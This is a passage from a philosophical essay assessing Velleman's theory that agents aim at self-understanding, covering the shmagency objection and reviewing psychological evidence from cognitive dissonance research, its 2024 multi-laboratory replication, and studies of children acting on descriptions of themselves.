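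Ferrero thinks agency is inescapable in another way. Someone who plays chess exercises agency, and so does someone who leaves the game. A player can also stop playing while he considers whether to play, but considering whether to be an agent requires deliberation, which is itself an exercise of agency. If the shmagent is really asking for a reason, he is already doing what agents do. If he is only uttering the words, he poses no challenge to Velleman.

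Velleman's own reply is similar. Silverstein quotes him asking whether the speaker is making an autonomous choice between alternatives or an "autonomish shmoice" between "alternatoids".

Silverstein uses this reply to separate two questions. One is whether to go on being an agent, which people face when they consider taking a nap, having a general anaesthetic or throwing themselves on a grenade to save others. Velleman's standard can answer this question, and the answer may be no. If a man is exhausted, going to sleep may make more sense than anything else, although he will stop trying to make sense once he is asleep. Silverstein thinks this doesn't undermine the standard, because a rule keeps its authority even when it directs someone to leave the place where it applies.

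The other question is whether a being that isn't an agent has a reason to become one. Silverstein thinks the question is unintelligible, because only something that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. For example, nobody wakes up for a reason, because a sleeping person can't yet do anything for a reason.

*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if they have no reason to be agents, so constitutivists don't need to find a reason to be one. Some other reasons seem to work the same way. A woman who became a parent by accident may have had no reason to become one, but she still has reasons to feed her child.

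#### Enoch's rejoinder

Enoch replied in 2011 that the question "Why should I be an agent rather than a shmagent?" makes sense even before anyone specifies who is asking. Silverstein answers that the question sounds intelligible because we hear it as an agent's question about whether to remain an agent.

Enoch also argued that being unable to avoid something doesn't make it right. Katsafanas quotes his remark that concluding "you should" do something because "you inescapably" do it is no better than concluding it because you actually do it. An alcoholic may be unable to escape his craving, but it doesn't follow that he should have another drink.

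Katsafanas thinks Enoch has overlooked the difference between doing something and aiming at it. A man who trips on a crack in the pavement hasn't succeeded or failed at anything, but an actor trying to trip on cue can do it well or badly. By the principle Katsafanas calls Success, having an aim gives a person some reason to achieve it. Nobody can escape the aim of action, but this shows only that everyone has the reasons it provides.

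But if every aim gives reasons, a terrorist who aims to kill civilians has a reason to plant a bomb in a crowd. Katsafanas accepts the parallel conclusion about an alcoholic who aims to have another drink, and adds that other reasons may outweigh this one. Some philosophers say instead that an aim gives someone reasons only if he has a reason to have that aim. Enoch can then ask again what reason anyone has to aim at making sense. Katsafanas suggests that action could be an exception, since it is hard to say what someone is asking for when he wants a reason to act at all. Even if that question makes no sense, it doesn't follow that the aim is worth having, so Velleman still faces the problem of the envious man and his neighbour's car.

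Enoch suggests that someone could also resist by taking part in agency half-heartedly, without accepting its aim as their own. Ferrero replies that someone who merely pretends to be an agent is still acting, because pretending is an action, whereas someone who merely pretends to play chess isn't playing chess. He adds that someone who meets the demands of agency reluctantly is still subject to them.

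#### Could a planner ask the question?

Ferrero's argument applies to agency in the broad sense of being able to respond to reasons, ask for them and give them. Anyone who asks why he should be an agent already has this ability. But having it doesn't obviously require wanting to understand oneself.

If the planners are possible, one of them could read Velleman's books, admit that he lacks the motive, and ask whether he has any reason to acquire it. He would understand the question and could weigh the answers, so Ferrero couldn't dismiss him as merely parroting it. According to Katsafanas, Enoch's objection succeeds if and only if someone can do something intentionally without the supposed aim of action.

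Silverstein would reply that a being without the aim couldn't be much like an agent. If the aim is what enables agents to act for reasons, a being without it would be more like a squirrel, which does many things, but not for reasons. Silverstein adds that Enoch has promised not to dispute his opponents' theories of action. This is a fair answer to Enoch, but it assumes that Velleman's theory is true, so it can't also be an argument for the theory. The necessity claim still needs support from Velleman's accounts of intention, autonomy and reasons. Ferrero recognises that the idea of a shmagent might raise doubts about a particular theory of agency, even if it doesn't refute constitutivism in general.

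Leffler (2019) argues in *The Constitution of Constitutivism* that the leading constitutivist theories, including Velleman's, rest on implausible assumptions about agency and face new versions of Enoch's objection. He keeps constitutivism but starts from the more familiar view that beliefs and desires cause actions, and argues that ideal agents' desires give us reasons to cooperate with others who cooperate.

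### Does making sense favour morality?

Even if every agent has the aim of understanding what he is doing, a rough idea may satisfy him. Katsafanas observes that someone can want to know about the Second World War and be satisfied with a popular book. Velleman needs agents to want more than a rough idea, because he thinks the better reason is the one that provides the better explanation. But the fact that agents know what they are doing is evidence only that they have the weaker aim.

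Velleman doesn't claim that the motive forbids murder. Katsafanas quotes him as saying that the norms he derives from agency "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it". In *How We Get Along* he argues for this by considering people who live together:

1. Each person tries to do what makes sense for him.
2. What makes sense for him depends on what the others are doing, as the customer who haggled in a shop with fixed prices discovered.
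3. So they develop common scenarios, such as ways of buying fish or settling a quarrel, and each person improvises within them.
4. These scenarios make up their way of life. Because they have to improvise together, it will come to resemble a morality in the very long run.

The fourth step is the hardest to establish, but an example shows how it might work. Suppose each trader in a market has his own private rule about when to honour a bargain. Nobody can tell whether a handshake has closed a deal or only opened the next round. If everyone treats a handshake as binding, they will all know what they are doing. They will also deal with one another more honestly, even if none of them adopted the rule for the sake of honesty.

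This is a plausible account of why people come to keep promises and tell the truth. A man who sells fake watches can't make his conduct intelligible to his customers without losing the sale. But some unjust arrangements are clear to everyone in them. In a house where servants use the back stairs and speak only when spoken to, they and their employers all know how to behave. Velleman could say that a servant who resents her position will find her own deference hard to understand. But he also accepts that people can absorb demeaning ideas about themselves, and a servant who believes she is inferior will find it easy to understand why she defers.

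Velleman claims only a tendency, so such a house doesn't refute him. But he needs to explain why people who want to make sense to one another would tend to leave this arrangement rather than settle into it.

Clark raises a different problem in a footnote. If the need to understand one another gradually leads people to want to treat each other well, they will have moral reasons, but those reasons may rest on their new wants and not on the motive for self-understanding alone. If Allen grew up among such people but never acquired those wants, Velleman still wouldn't have shown that Allen has a reason to spare his uncle.

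#### The vicious person who makes sense

Rees argues that some vicious people would make less sense, to themselves and to others, if they reformed. Some would even make more sense by becoming worse. Suppose a man of sixty has been a miser all his life, but now and then he gives a beggar a few coins and can't think why. His family expects him to be stingy and knows how to deal with it. If he became generous, he would puzzle everyone, including himself. A simpler way for him to make sense would be to stop giving money to beggars.

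Velleman discusses a person whose laziness frustrates her ambitions. She would make more sense to herself if she overcame it, because what she does would then fit what she wants. Rees points out that she could also resolve the conflict by giving up her ambitions. Velleman has to assume that she can't do this, or that she would understand herself less well if she did. That may be true of someone who has always wanted to be a surgeon, but it is less likely to be true of someone with a vague idea that she might write a novel.

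Velleman could make a similar case about the miser. The coins he has given show that he feels pity, and he may still feel it after he stops giving. If the pity is strong, he will find walking past the beggar harder to understand than giving. But a meaner man would feel less pity and have less of a conflict to resolve, so the argument would give him less reason to change.

The earlier argument about living together doesn't help much with this man either. Unlike the seller of fake watches, he doesn't need to deceive anyone. His neighbours know that he won't lend them a ladder, so they ask someone else.

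### A motive that people can't help having

Clark suggests that Velleman could give up the necessity claim and rely on human nature instead. In *How We Get Along*, Velleman says that the aim of self-understanding is both constitutively inescapable, because nobody can be an agent without it, and naturally inescapable, because human beings can put it aside only temporarily. If it is only naturally inescapable, there could be agents who lack the motive, but human beings would not be among them.

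This would preserve much of what Velleman wants. His argument about living together is about human communities, so it doesn't depend on whether planners are possible. He could also still say that some reasons apply to people regardless of their other wants, but those reasons would no longer apply to everyone who can deliberate. If Allen turned out to have been born without the motive, Velleman would have to admit that Allen is an agent to whom these reasons don't apply.

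Clark says Velleman would still have to show three things: that there is a single motive human beings can't help having, that their particular attempts to make sense come from it, and that some reasons rest on it alone. Psychological experiments could provide evidence about the first two. The third depends on what a reason is, so no experiment could establish it.

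## What evidence could show, and the evidence from cognitive dissonance

If people can't help wanting to make sense to themselves, psychologists should be able to find signs of it in their behaviour, but that behaviour might have some other cause. Experiments would have to establish four things to support the psychological claim, and for each one, some findings would count against Velleman.

1. *People fit their conduct and their self-conception to each other.* Suppose a woman who thinks of herself as patient shouts at a child. She might decide that she is less patient than she thought, find a special explanation for the shouting, or take more care next time. If people mostly noticed such clashes and left them alone, Velleman would be wrong.
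2. *They do this from a motive.* The woman might conclude that she is impatient simply because the evidence points that way, as she would conclude from a wet street that it had rained. If people who couldn't explain their own behaviour were untroubled by this and made no effort to explain it, that would suggest that no motive is at work.
3. *The motive is for understanding and not for self-esteem.* If people adjusted their view of themselves only when the result was flattering, or stopped looking for an explanation as soon as someone praised them, self-enhancement would be the better explanation.
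4. *The motive works in ordinary action.* If it showed up only when psychologists tricked people, or affected only what people said about their past and never what they did next, it would not help to govern their conduct.

In his 2000 essay on self psychology, Velleman admits that most of his evidence is indirect, because experimenters have to force the motive into the open. They observe only "the knocks and shudders that such a mechanism emits when put under stress", not the mechanism of agency running normally. He adds that we often learn how things normally work by putting them in abnormal conditions. A doctor does this when he puts a patient on a treadmill to examine his heart, but he already knows that the patient has a heart and roughly what it does. Psychologists who study self-understanding have to infer what kind of mechanism is at work from its effects under stress, and several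 kinds might produce the same effects.

### A lie for a dollar

The largest body of research that Velleman uses concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are supposed to feel when their thoughts are inconsistent. In Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith's classic 1959 experiment, people performed an extremely tedious task. The experimenter then asked them to tell the next person that it was enjoyable, and offered some of them $1 and others $20. Those paid $1 came to believe that the task was enjoyable, while those paid $20 still believed that it was tedious.

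Festinger and Carlsmith thought that the people who received $1 felt more dissonance between their opinion and what they had said, and changed their opinion to reduce it. Velleman thinks they didn't explain this clearly, and he prefers the version that Elliot Aronson proposed in 1968. Someone who finds a task boring would expect himself to say that it was boring, but he has said the opposite. He can't take back what he said, but he can come to think that he enjoyed the task, and then what he said is what he would have expected.

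Aronson described this predicament in terms of expectations, and Velleman adds that it is also a failure of explanation. A man who was bored but said he had fun can't explain why he said so. If he had enjoyed himself, the explanation would be obvious.

Velleman points out that this reading depends on two assumptions. One, which he takes from the psychologist Harold Kelley, is that nobody in the experiment fully understood why they had lied. They lied mainly because a scientist in a laboratory asked them to, and people seldom realise how strong that kind of pressure is. According to Velleman, a later experiment by Sherman found that people greatly underestimated how readily they would comply with such requests. The $20 probably wouldn't have been enough to make most of them lie for a stranger in the street. So both groups were probably mistaken about why they lied, but $20 seemed enough to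 explain the lie and $1 did not.

The other assumption is that people who changed their opinion didn't notice the change. If a man knew he had started to like the task only after praising it, his new opinion wouldn't explain the praise, so he has to believe he liked it all along.

Even if Velleman is right about all this, the experiment concerns only people looking back on what they have done. As he acknowledges, by the time someone feels dissonance, it is too late to make the behaviour fit the self-conception. His theory of action requires the motive to restrain or prompt people before they act. He claims that the same desire operates both before and after acting, but the experiment gives no evidence for this.

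### Bem's observer

Daryl Bem explained the results without assuming that the subjects felt any discomfort. In his theory of self-perception, people often infer their own attitudes from their behavior, as an onlooker would. If you heard a man praise a task for $1, you would conclude that he probably liked it, because a dollar is too little to explain the praise. If he had received $20, you would conclude nothing about his opinion, because the money would explain what he said. Bem proposed that the man reasons about himself in the same way.

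If Bem is right, people fit their self-conception to their conduct by drawing conclusions from what they do, not because a clash between the two bothers them. The man who received $1, for example, draws a reasonable conclusion from poor evidence.

Velleman replies that Bem has assumed a motive without noticing it. When someone's conduct isn't clear at a glance, we work it out only if we want to know. The man in Bem's example asks himself what his attitude is and keeps going until he has an answer. Velleman concludes that the man wants to understand himself, and that Bem and Aronson are describing the same activity. They disagree only about whether the man had an unsatisfactory explanation before he found a satisfactory one.

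Velleman recounts in a footnote that Kelley gave a paper to a 1967 symposium on motivation, arguing that people interpret events as if they wanted to master the causes at work around them. Bem commented that the strongest motivation to emerge was Kelley's need to understand why he was there. This delights Velleman, because Bem has explained Kelley's behaviour by the very need that Bem disputes. But Bem could reply that Kelley's need to justify his invitation tells us little about people in general.

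There is also a simpler source for the question that Bem's man asks. Psychologists find out whether people enjoyed a task by asking them, and someone who has to answer will think about it even if he otherwise wouldn't have. His motive may be only to be helpful or to finish the session.

Even if Velleman won the argument with Bem, he might not have shown that people have the motive his theory requires, because curiosity about oneself would not restrain anyone who didn't also dislike being puzzled. He would still need evidence that people feel something like the discomfort that Bem left out.

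### Evidence of discomfort

Suppose a student swallows a harmless pill that she believes will make her tense, then writes an essay in favour of a policy she opposes. If Bem is right, the pill should not affect her opinion, because she will draw the same conclusion from the essay with or without it. But if people change their opinions to get rid of discomfort, she may keep hers, because she can blame the pill for the discomfort.

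A 1974 experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper relied on this kind of reasoning, and psychologists usually cite it as evidence that people who attribute their discomfort to something else don't change their attitudes. In 1994 Andrew Elliot and Patricia Devine reported that people felt discomfort after writing against their own views and that the discomfort eased once they changed their minds. Velleman cites both papers and three others to support his claim that later research has shown the correct explanation to be motivational.

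If these findings are sound, they rebut Bem's account, since a mere inference shouldn't depend on what someone thinks is making her tense. But they don't show what the discomfort is about, because the student could blame a pill for any of several feelings. She may dislike having done something she can't explain, feel guilty about helping a cause she thinks harmful, or be afraid that her friends will find out.

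The experiments were also very small. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists the sample sizes of 104 earlier experiments in which people wrote essays against their own views. Zanna and Cooper had 70 people in seven conditions, or ten in each. The list includes four of the five papers that Velleman cites on this point. Of the five experiments in those four papers, four had an average of ten people per condition and the other had 24. With groups of ten, a few unusual people can create a difference between conditions or hide one.

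### Not wanting to look foolish

Someone who has lied to a stranger for a dollar has a second reason to feel uncomfortable, which is that he looks foolish and perhaps dishonest. If he decides that the task was fun, he can believe that he told the truth and did nothing wrong. So he might change his opinion to protect his self-esteem rather than to understand himself.

Velleman cites Claude Steele and Thomas Liu's 1983 article for this explanation. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) summarises the article as showing that self-affirmation, which means expressing or recalling something one values about oneself, reduces the change in attitude. Suppose the man who lied for a dollar is passionate about music, and the experimenter lets him say so before asking about the task. He now has a better opinion of himself,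 but he is no nearer to knowing why he lied. If this keeps him from changing his mind about the task, his motive for changing it seems to have been the desire for a good opinion of himself.

Velleman has two answers. The first is that, according to dissonance theory, people dislike what they can't explain, which is compatible with their also disliking looking foolish. The second is Aronson's suggestion that people who consider themselves rational will find a pointless lie inconsistent with that belief, so a threat to their self-esteem also threatens their understanding of themselves. But this second answer doesn't account for the effect of self-affirmation, because talking about music doesn't make the lie any more consistent with being rational.

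Velleman could say that talking about music reminds the man of who he is, so one odd remark matters less to his overall picture of himself. That may be true, and I think a defender of Velleman should say it, but nobody would have predicted it from his theory beforehand. The evidence on the other side isn't strong either. According to Sleegers and colleagues' list, one of Steele and Liu's experiments had 76 people in six conditions, and another had 24 people in four.

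Velleman concedes that if a desire not to look foolish can completely explain the results, dissonance theory will have lost most of its empirical support. He mentions experimenters who claim to have found dissonance effects that self-enhancement can't explain, but he doesn't rely on them.

The $1 experiment can't separate the two motives, because believing that the task was fun satisfies both. To separate them, psychologists would need people for whom the intelligible conclusion is unflattering. A man who already thinks he would say anything for money can easily explain the lie. If he wants only to understand himself, he doesn't need to change his opinion of the task.

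### Predicting either result

In 1972 Mark Snyder and Ebbe Ebbesen tried to decide between dissonance theory and Bem's theory. They ran a standard dissonance experiment with 228 people in nine conditions. They reminded some people of their initial opinion, others of the behaviour that conflicted with it, and others of both.

Snyder and Ebbesen found evidence favouring Bem's theory over dissonance theory. They reasoned that if dissonance theory is correct, people who are thinking of their original opinion should be more inclined to change it, because they are more aware of the conflict. If Bem is correct, these people should be less inclined to change it, because someone who has just remembered that he was bored won't infer from his behaviour that he was having fun.

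Velleman denies that dissonance theory made the prediction. He discusses the case as if the people had lied about a boring task, as in the $1 experiment. A man who has just remembered that he was bored is more aware that his boredom conflicts with his praise. But he is also more aware that his boredom would conflict with a new belief that he enjoyed himself, which he could adopt only by admitting that he had changed his mind for no apparent reason. So the reminder makes both positions less comfortable. What he does will depend on things like what the task was, whether he is the sort of person who lies, and whether he is often unsure what he likes. Velleman says the theory can't make a definite prediction in a case so "underdescribed". He thinks making sense of things is a single, holistic process that nobody has reduced to an algorithm, and probably nobody can.

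This seems right about what people do when they try to understand themselves, and it lets Velleman explain why the experiment didn't refute him. But it also means that the result can't support him, because a result supports a theory only if the theory made that result more likely than its rivals did. Suppose Bem's theory gives a 90% chance that the reminder will reduce the change of opinion, while Velleman's, being neutral, gives 50%. A reduction is then 1.8 times as likely on Bem's theory as on Velleman's, so it gives some support to Bem. (The percentages are invented, but any figure above 50% for Bem would favour him.) The opposite result would have favoured Velleman by five to one, even though he had predicted neither result.

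Velleman can still claim support from the $1 experiment, because his theory makes a prediction there even though those people also differed in their honesty and their taste for dull tasks. If chance decides who goes into which of two large groups, individual differences should roughly balance out. The remaining difference is that only one group has what looks like an adequate explanation of its behaviour. If people want to understand themselves, the other group should be more inclined to invent one. The reminder in Snyder and Ebbesen's experiment doesn't add or remove an explanation in this simple way, so the theory can make a definite prediction about the $1 experiment without making one about theirs.

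That makes the theory testable, and it also means that Velleman can't appeal to the complexity of self-understanding to dismiss results that don't fit. Whenever experimenters give one group an explanation for its own behavior and withhold it from another, he should expect the second group to change more.

### The multi-laboratory replication

Most later experimenters stopped varying the payment. They asked students to write in favour of something the students opposed, and varied how free the students felt to refuse. For Velleman's purposes, an instruction to write is equivalent to the $20, because it lets the student explain why she wrote the essay. A student who has just heard that she may refuse can't explain her essay in this way.

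Vaidis and colleagues tested this effect with a much larger sample than anyone had used before. They improved the design of a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which 30 students wrote about banning alcohol on campus. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. In almost all the laboratories, the unwelcome policy was a rise in tuition fees. The researchers published their analysis plan before collecting the data, so that they couldn't choose a method to suit the results.

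The students first read that a university committee was considering the policy. One group wrote arguments for it after the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. Another group also wrote arguments for it, but the experimenter simply told them to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for future committees to look into. Right after writing, all three groups rated the policy from 1 (strong disagreement) to 9 (strong agreement). Most students had already rated it at least a week earlier. The groups later rated how free they had felt to refuse, and how uncomfortable and conflicted they had felt while writing.

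| Group | Freedom to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change in support | Discomfort (1–5) | Feeling conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Wrote for the policy, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

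Students who heard the reminder felt freer to refuse, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions. The two groups who wrote for the policy ended up almost equally opposed to it. The difference between them was −0.03 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary), and the data are hard to reconcile with a true effect of more than about 0.04 in the predicted direction. The average effect was 0.51 in one earlier survey of the research and 0.81 in another, and the effect in Croyle and Cooper's own experiment was 2.40.

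Writing for the policy did make a difference, whether or not the students felt free to refuse. Those who had been reminded of their freedom were about half a point more favourable than those who wrote about other topics (0.26 standard deviations). Leaving out students who disobeyed the instructions didn't change the pattern.

#### Why opinions moved

The remaining effect could still come from dissonance, since only the students who wrote for the policy had contradicted themselves. These students also felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted. Vaidis and colleagues think this counts against Bem, whose theory involves no such feelings.

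But Bem can accept that it is unpleasant to write what you don't believe. He only has to deny that the unpleasantness changes your mind, and the researchers found no sign that it did. Among the students who wrote for the policy after hearing that they could refuse, those who felt more uncomfortable ended up *less* favourable to it. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this, because they didn't design the experiment to test the role of feelings. They also asked about feelings only after asking for opinions, so any students who felt better because they had changed their minds might have remembered less discomfort.

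Vaidis and colleagues also mention self-persuasion. A student who spends five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may think of one she finds quite good. She would then oppose higher fees a little less, and this could happen without her opinion of herself playing any part.

The ratings of discomfort count more heavily against Velleman. The students who had only been told to begin felt as uncomfortable as the students who could have refused. If people dislike what they can't explain about themselves, the first group should have felt better, since they had a readier explanation. The students' discomfort seems to have come from contradicting their own opinions, not from being unable to explain why they did so.

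Acting inconsistently is different from being unable to explain one's action, although most dissonance experiments don't separate the two. *The Motive to Maintain a Consistent Self*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of someone who believes in saving water and takes a long, hot shower. She is inconsistent, but she isn't puzzled, because she knows that hot showers are pleasant. Velleman holds that people want consistency because they want things to be intelligible, so discomfort that people feel even when they can explain themselves isn't evidence for the motive he proposes.

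#### Excuses and objections

Velleman could answer that all the students had a good explanation for what they wrote. The instructions said that the committee already had enough arguments against the policy and now wanted some in favour. A student who wrote them could say that she was helping the committee to hear both sides, whether or not she was free to refuse. She would then not need to invent an explanation, so his theory would predict no difference between the groups.

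I find this plausible, but it would undermine Velleman's own evidence. The replicators based their instructions on Croyle and Cooper's experiment and others like it. If the students in the replication could so easily explain why they wrote their essays, the earlier students presumably could too, in which case the changes of opinion that earlier experimenters reported didn't come from a failure of self-explanation.

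Dissonance researchers have raised other objections. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the students who were told to begin rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. They may have felt free enough to experience dissonance, in which case the experiment had no proper comparison group. Sleegers and colleagues reply that such groups gave even higher ratings in nine earlier studies, all of which the experimenters interpreted as supporting the theory.

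Another set of critics, Pauer and colleagues, reanalysed the data and found that among students who wrote for the policy, those who felt freer changed their opinions more, as dissonance theory predicts. However, students with strong opinions may have felt less free while writing and also been less willing to change their minds, which would produce the same pattern without dissonance. The reanalysis also found the opposite pattern among students who wrote about other topics, and it is unclear how dissonance theory would explain that.

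The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that students might have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter, like a student who blames a pill. Sleegers and colleagues answer that this should have eliminated the difference between writing for the policy and writing about something else, but the difference remained. They also object that dissonance theory risks becoming impossible to refute. If people change their opinions, a dissonance theorist can say that they were reducing dissonance. If they don't, he can say that they blamed their discomfort on something else or decided that the matter was trivial. Velleman's treatment of Snyder and Ebbesen is open to the same objection.

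### What Velleman can still use

Velleman wrote in 2000 that psychologists had replicated the effect "hundreds if not thousands of times". He treated its existence as settled and only its explanation as controversial. Few people would have disagreed with him then, but the number of experiments now looks much less impressive. In the 104 that Sleegers and colleagues list, the median number of people in each condition was 13.5, and none of the experimenters had registered their plans in advance. By a standard calculation, an experimenter needs about 86 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size in social psychology. When most experiments are this small and journals prefer positive results, many positive results can accumulate even if the effect is weak or absent. Sleegers and colleagues mention other psychological effects that dozens or hundreds of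 studies seemed to support until large replications failed to find them.

The replication doesn't show that dissonance theory is false, and the researchers say they never meant to test the whole theory. They also didn't repeat Festinger and Carlsmith's famous 1959 experiment, Velleman's favourite example. People may find it harder to explain to themselves why they lied to a stranger for a dollar than why they wrote an essay for a committee, so a test of the same quality might confirm the 1959 result. Until someone carries one out, there is reason to doubt that result, because similar results in the field have turned out to be unreliable.

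Researchers are still following up the replication. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* sets out a plan to reanalyse the same data to see whether the effects depend on how people define themselves and how individualistic their country is. This matters to Velleman because the psychological claim is about human beings in general, not only those who think of themselves as individuals first. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, discusses evidence from outside the laboratory, including research on military conscription, fraternity hazing, and the prophetic group described in the book *When Prophecy Fails*. Such evidence has the advantage that people's conduct matters to them, but their motives will be hard to tell apart. A man who comes to love the fraternity that humiliated him might be trying to understand why he put up with it,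 he might be trying not to feel like a fool, or he might just have made friends there.

For now, the dissonance research gives Velleman little support. The large replication suggests that people's opinions shift slightly towards what they have written, and that contradicting themselves makes them uncomfortable. It doesn't suggest that the discomfort causes the shift, or that either is related to lacking an explanation. The older experiments that seemed to establish a motive are too small to be strong evidence, and self-enhancement would explain many of their results just as well as a wish to understand would. None of these experiments shows the motive influencing ordinary action, because the subjects were adjusting their opinions after they had acted.

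This is evidence that people lack the motive only in so far as Velleman's theory predicted a difference that the replicators didn't find. He also cared less about dissonance than about the motive he thought lay behind it. In the same essay, he says he prefers to draw further evidence from effects that don't clearly involve dissonance. In many of the experiments on those effects, psychologists first give people a description of themselves and then watch what they do.

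## Evidence from acting on descriptions of oneself

If a teacher tells a girl that she is tidy and the girl then picks up her sweet wrappers, the description comes before the conduct, as Velleman's theory of action requires. Experiments of this kind could therefore show that the motive operates in ordinary action, which is one of the four things his evidence has to establish. But they support him only if the girl picks up the wrappers to make sense to herself, not to please her teacher or feel good about herself.

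### Tidy children and helpful children

Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to teach fifth graders not to litter. They repeatedly told one group that they were neat and tidy, told another that they should be, and told a third nothing on the subject. Telling the children what they were like, which the psychologists called attribution, worked considerably better than persuasion.

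A blog post by Cass (2014), *you are tidy be tidy attribution*, reports that each group was a single classroom and that the teachers kept up their remarks for eight days. Beforehand, the researchers gave the pupils a written assignment, told them to put it in the bin, and counted how many did. In the attribution class 15% did, compared with 16% in the persuasion class and 20% in the third class, which heard nothing. Two weeks after the lessons, the attribution class was still doing better, while the persuasion class had fallen back to about the level of the third.

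Each method was tried in only one classroom, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the class. The attribution class may have had a better teacher, or its children may have copied a popular classmate who started using the bin. Adding more children to the same three rooms would not remove this problem.

The 15% figure also raises a question for Velleman. If most of the class ignored the bin even when told to use it, they were not tidy. According to Prescott Lecky, people can't absorb an idea that conflicts with how they see themselves, so a boy who knew he dropped litter should have rejected the teacher's description of him as tidy. Velleman could say that few children have a settled view of themselves as litterers, so they could accept the teacher's. But the boy may also have accepted the description because it was nice to hear.

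In a second study, Miller and his colleagues told second graders that they were good at arithmetic or worked hard at it. These children improved more than children who heard that they ought to be good at it or work hard, and more than children who heard nothing. But children whom the researchers simply rewarded for solving problems also did well, and rewards work without changing people's views of themselves.

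Miller and his colleagues suggested an explanation that doesn't involve a wish for self-understanding. Telling a child that she *should* be tidy implies that she isn't, while telling her that she *is* tidy hides that the teacher wants something from her. Velleman sees the difficulty, which is that the study may have compared a pleasant remark with a slightly unpleasant one, and it would be no surprise if the pleasant one worked better.

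#### Marbles and pencils

In 1980 Joan Grusec and Erica Redler tried to remove this difference by comparing attribution with praise. Velleman describes the experiment in his essay on self psychology. Children won marbles in a game, and an experimenter got them to put some in a bowl for poor children. She praised some of the children for sharing, told others that sharing showed they liked to help people, and made no comment to the rest. The children then played on their own while an experimenter watched through a one-way mirror. At the end they received coloured pencils and could put some in a box for classmates who had not taken part.

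Among eight-year-olds, praise and attribution increased gifts of marbles equally, but only attribution increased gifts of pencils. Later, the same children helped another experimenter prepare materials for toy houses, and again heard praise, a description of themselves as helpful, or nothing. When left alone with a toy, only those who had been described as helpful were more inclined to keep helping. A week or two later, they could give drawings and craft materials to children in hospital. The attribution group gave the most, but the children gave too little overall for a full statistical analysis.

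The results depended on age. Neither remark affected children of five and six, while both worked equally well at ten. Grusec and Redler suggested that the youngest children didn't understand what a lasting trait is, and that the oldest understood it well enough to conclude for themselves that they were helpful people when an adult praised them for sharing.

Nancy Eisenberg and her colleagues found some independent support for this suggestion in the late 1980s. They used the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone asks for a small favour to make the other person more likely to agree to a later one. They gave children prize coupons, persuaded some of them to donate a few to the poor, and then gave them further chances to share. The technique worked only on children old enough to understand that traits last. Among these, it worked better on those who scored higher on a separate measure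 of their wish to be consistent.

This last finding is the most useful for Velleman, because the researchers measured something like his motive directly instead of inferring it from the children's behaviour. But a child can want to be consistent without wanting to understand herself, and children who want to be consistent may also be more eager to please. Velleman mentions a 1995 study by Gorassini and Olson that went against the idea that self-consistency explains how the technique works on adults.

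Velleman also concedes that all the children heard something flattering, so a girl who is told that she is helpful may give away her pencils to hear it again. He replies that this wouldn't necessarily explain why attribution did more than praise, since praise is flattering too, but he admits that the difference may be too subtle to settle the question.

The effect may also come from a difference between the two particular remarks. Henderlong and Lepper argue in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* that praise can strengthen a child's motivation, weaken it or leave it unchanged, depending on things like whether it seems sincere and what it implies about the causes of the child's success. Praise for sharing marbles implies that sharing marbles is good, while "You like helping people" implies that helping in general is good, which includes sharing pencils. A child who only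 wanted adults' approval would therefore learn more from the second remark.

### Unflattering descriptions

Psychologists can avoid this problem by giving people descriptions they don't want to fit. If a woman hears that she is mean and then becomes meaner, she can hardly be doing it to think well of herself.

In *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity* (Kraut, 1973), some people who gave to a charity were told they were charitable, and some who refused were told they were uncharitable. The rest were given no label. Later, a canvasser for a second charity asked all of them for money. Those who had been called charitable gave more than the other donors, and those who had been called uncharitable gave less than the others who had refused.

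Velleman mentions Kraut's study in a footnote, as one of several in which self-enhancement might explain why people lived up to a positive description. But Kraut also found that people who were told they were uncharitable gave less. Wanting to think well of themselves would have given them a reason to give more, so this half of the result supports Velleman's view better than he realises.

Still, a man whom one collector has just called mean may feel less friendly towards the next one. To rule this out, Kraut would have needed a group who heard something equally rude but unrelated to charity. Kraut also thought a label might change what people expect to happen if they give. A man who thinks collectors already regard him as mean may expect no thanks for a small gift, and so keep his money.

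#### Succeeding when one expects to fail

In the classic experiment on negative self-conceptions, Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith (1962) showed people photographs and asked them to pick out the schizophrenics. The photographs actually came at random from a Harvard yearbook, so people could not judge how well they were doing, and the experimenters could invent their scores. According to these scores, some people did well or badly throughout, while others failed many times and then began to succeed, or the reverse.

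Everyone then had a chance to do the last set again. People whose results had seemed to change altered more of their answers, even when the change was for the better. Those whose results had seemed to improve apparently gave up answers they believed were correct, as if they preferred to go on failing.

If the result is sound, self-enhancement can't easily explain it. But a person might avoid success for other reasons. He may not trust a sudden run of good scores, or he may fear that people will expect more of him and be disappointed. It's also unclear whether failing would make more sense to him. People usually get better with practice, so "I've got the hang of it" would explain his new scores.

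Other psychologists have had only intermittent success in replicating the result. William Swann suggested in 1986 that people defend only the beliefs about themselves that they are fairly certain of, whereas most of the replications gave people a new belief about their ability at a task they had never tried. Someone who has believed for only ten minutes that he can't recognise schizophrenics has little reason to defend that belief. Velleman points out that the most persuasive replication, by Jeanne Marecek and David Mettee in 1972, found the effect in people who already had a low opinion of themselves and were relatively sure of it.

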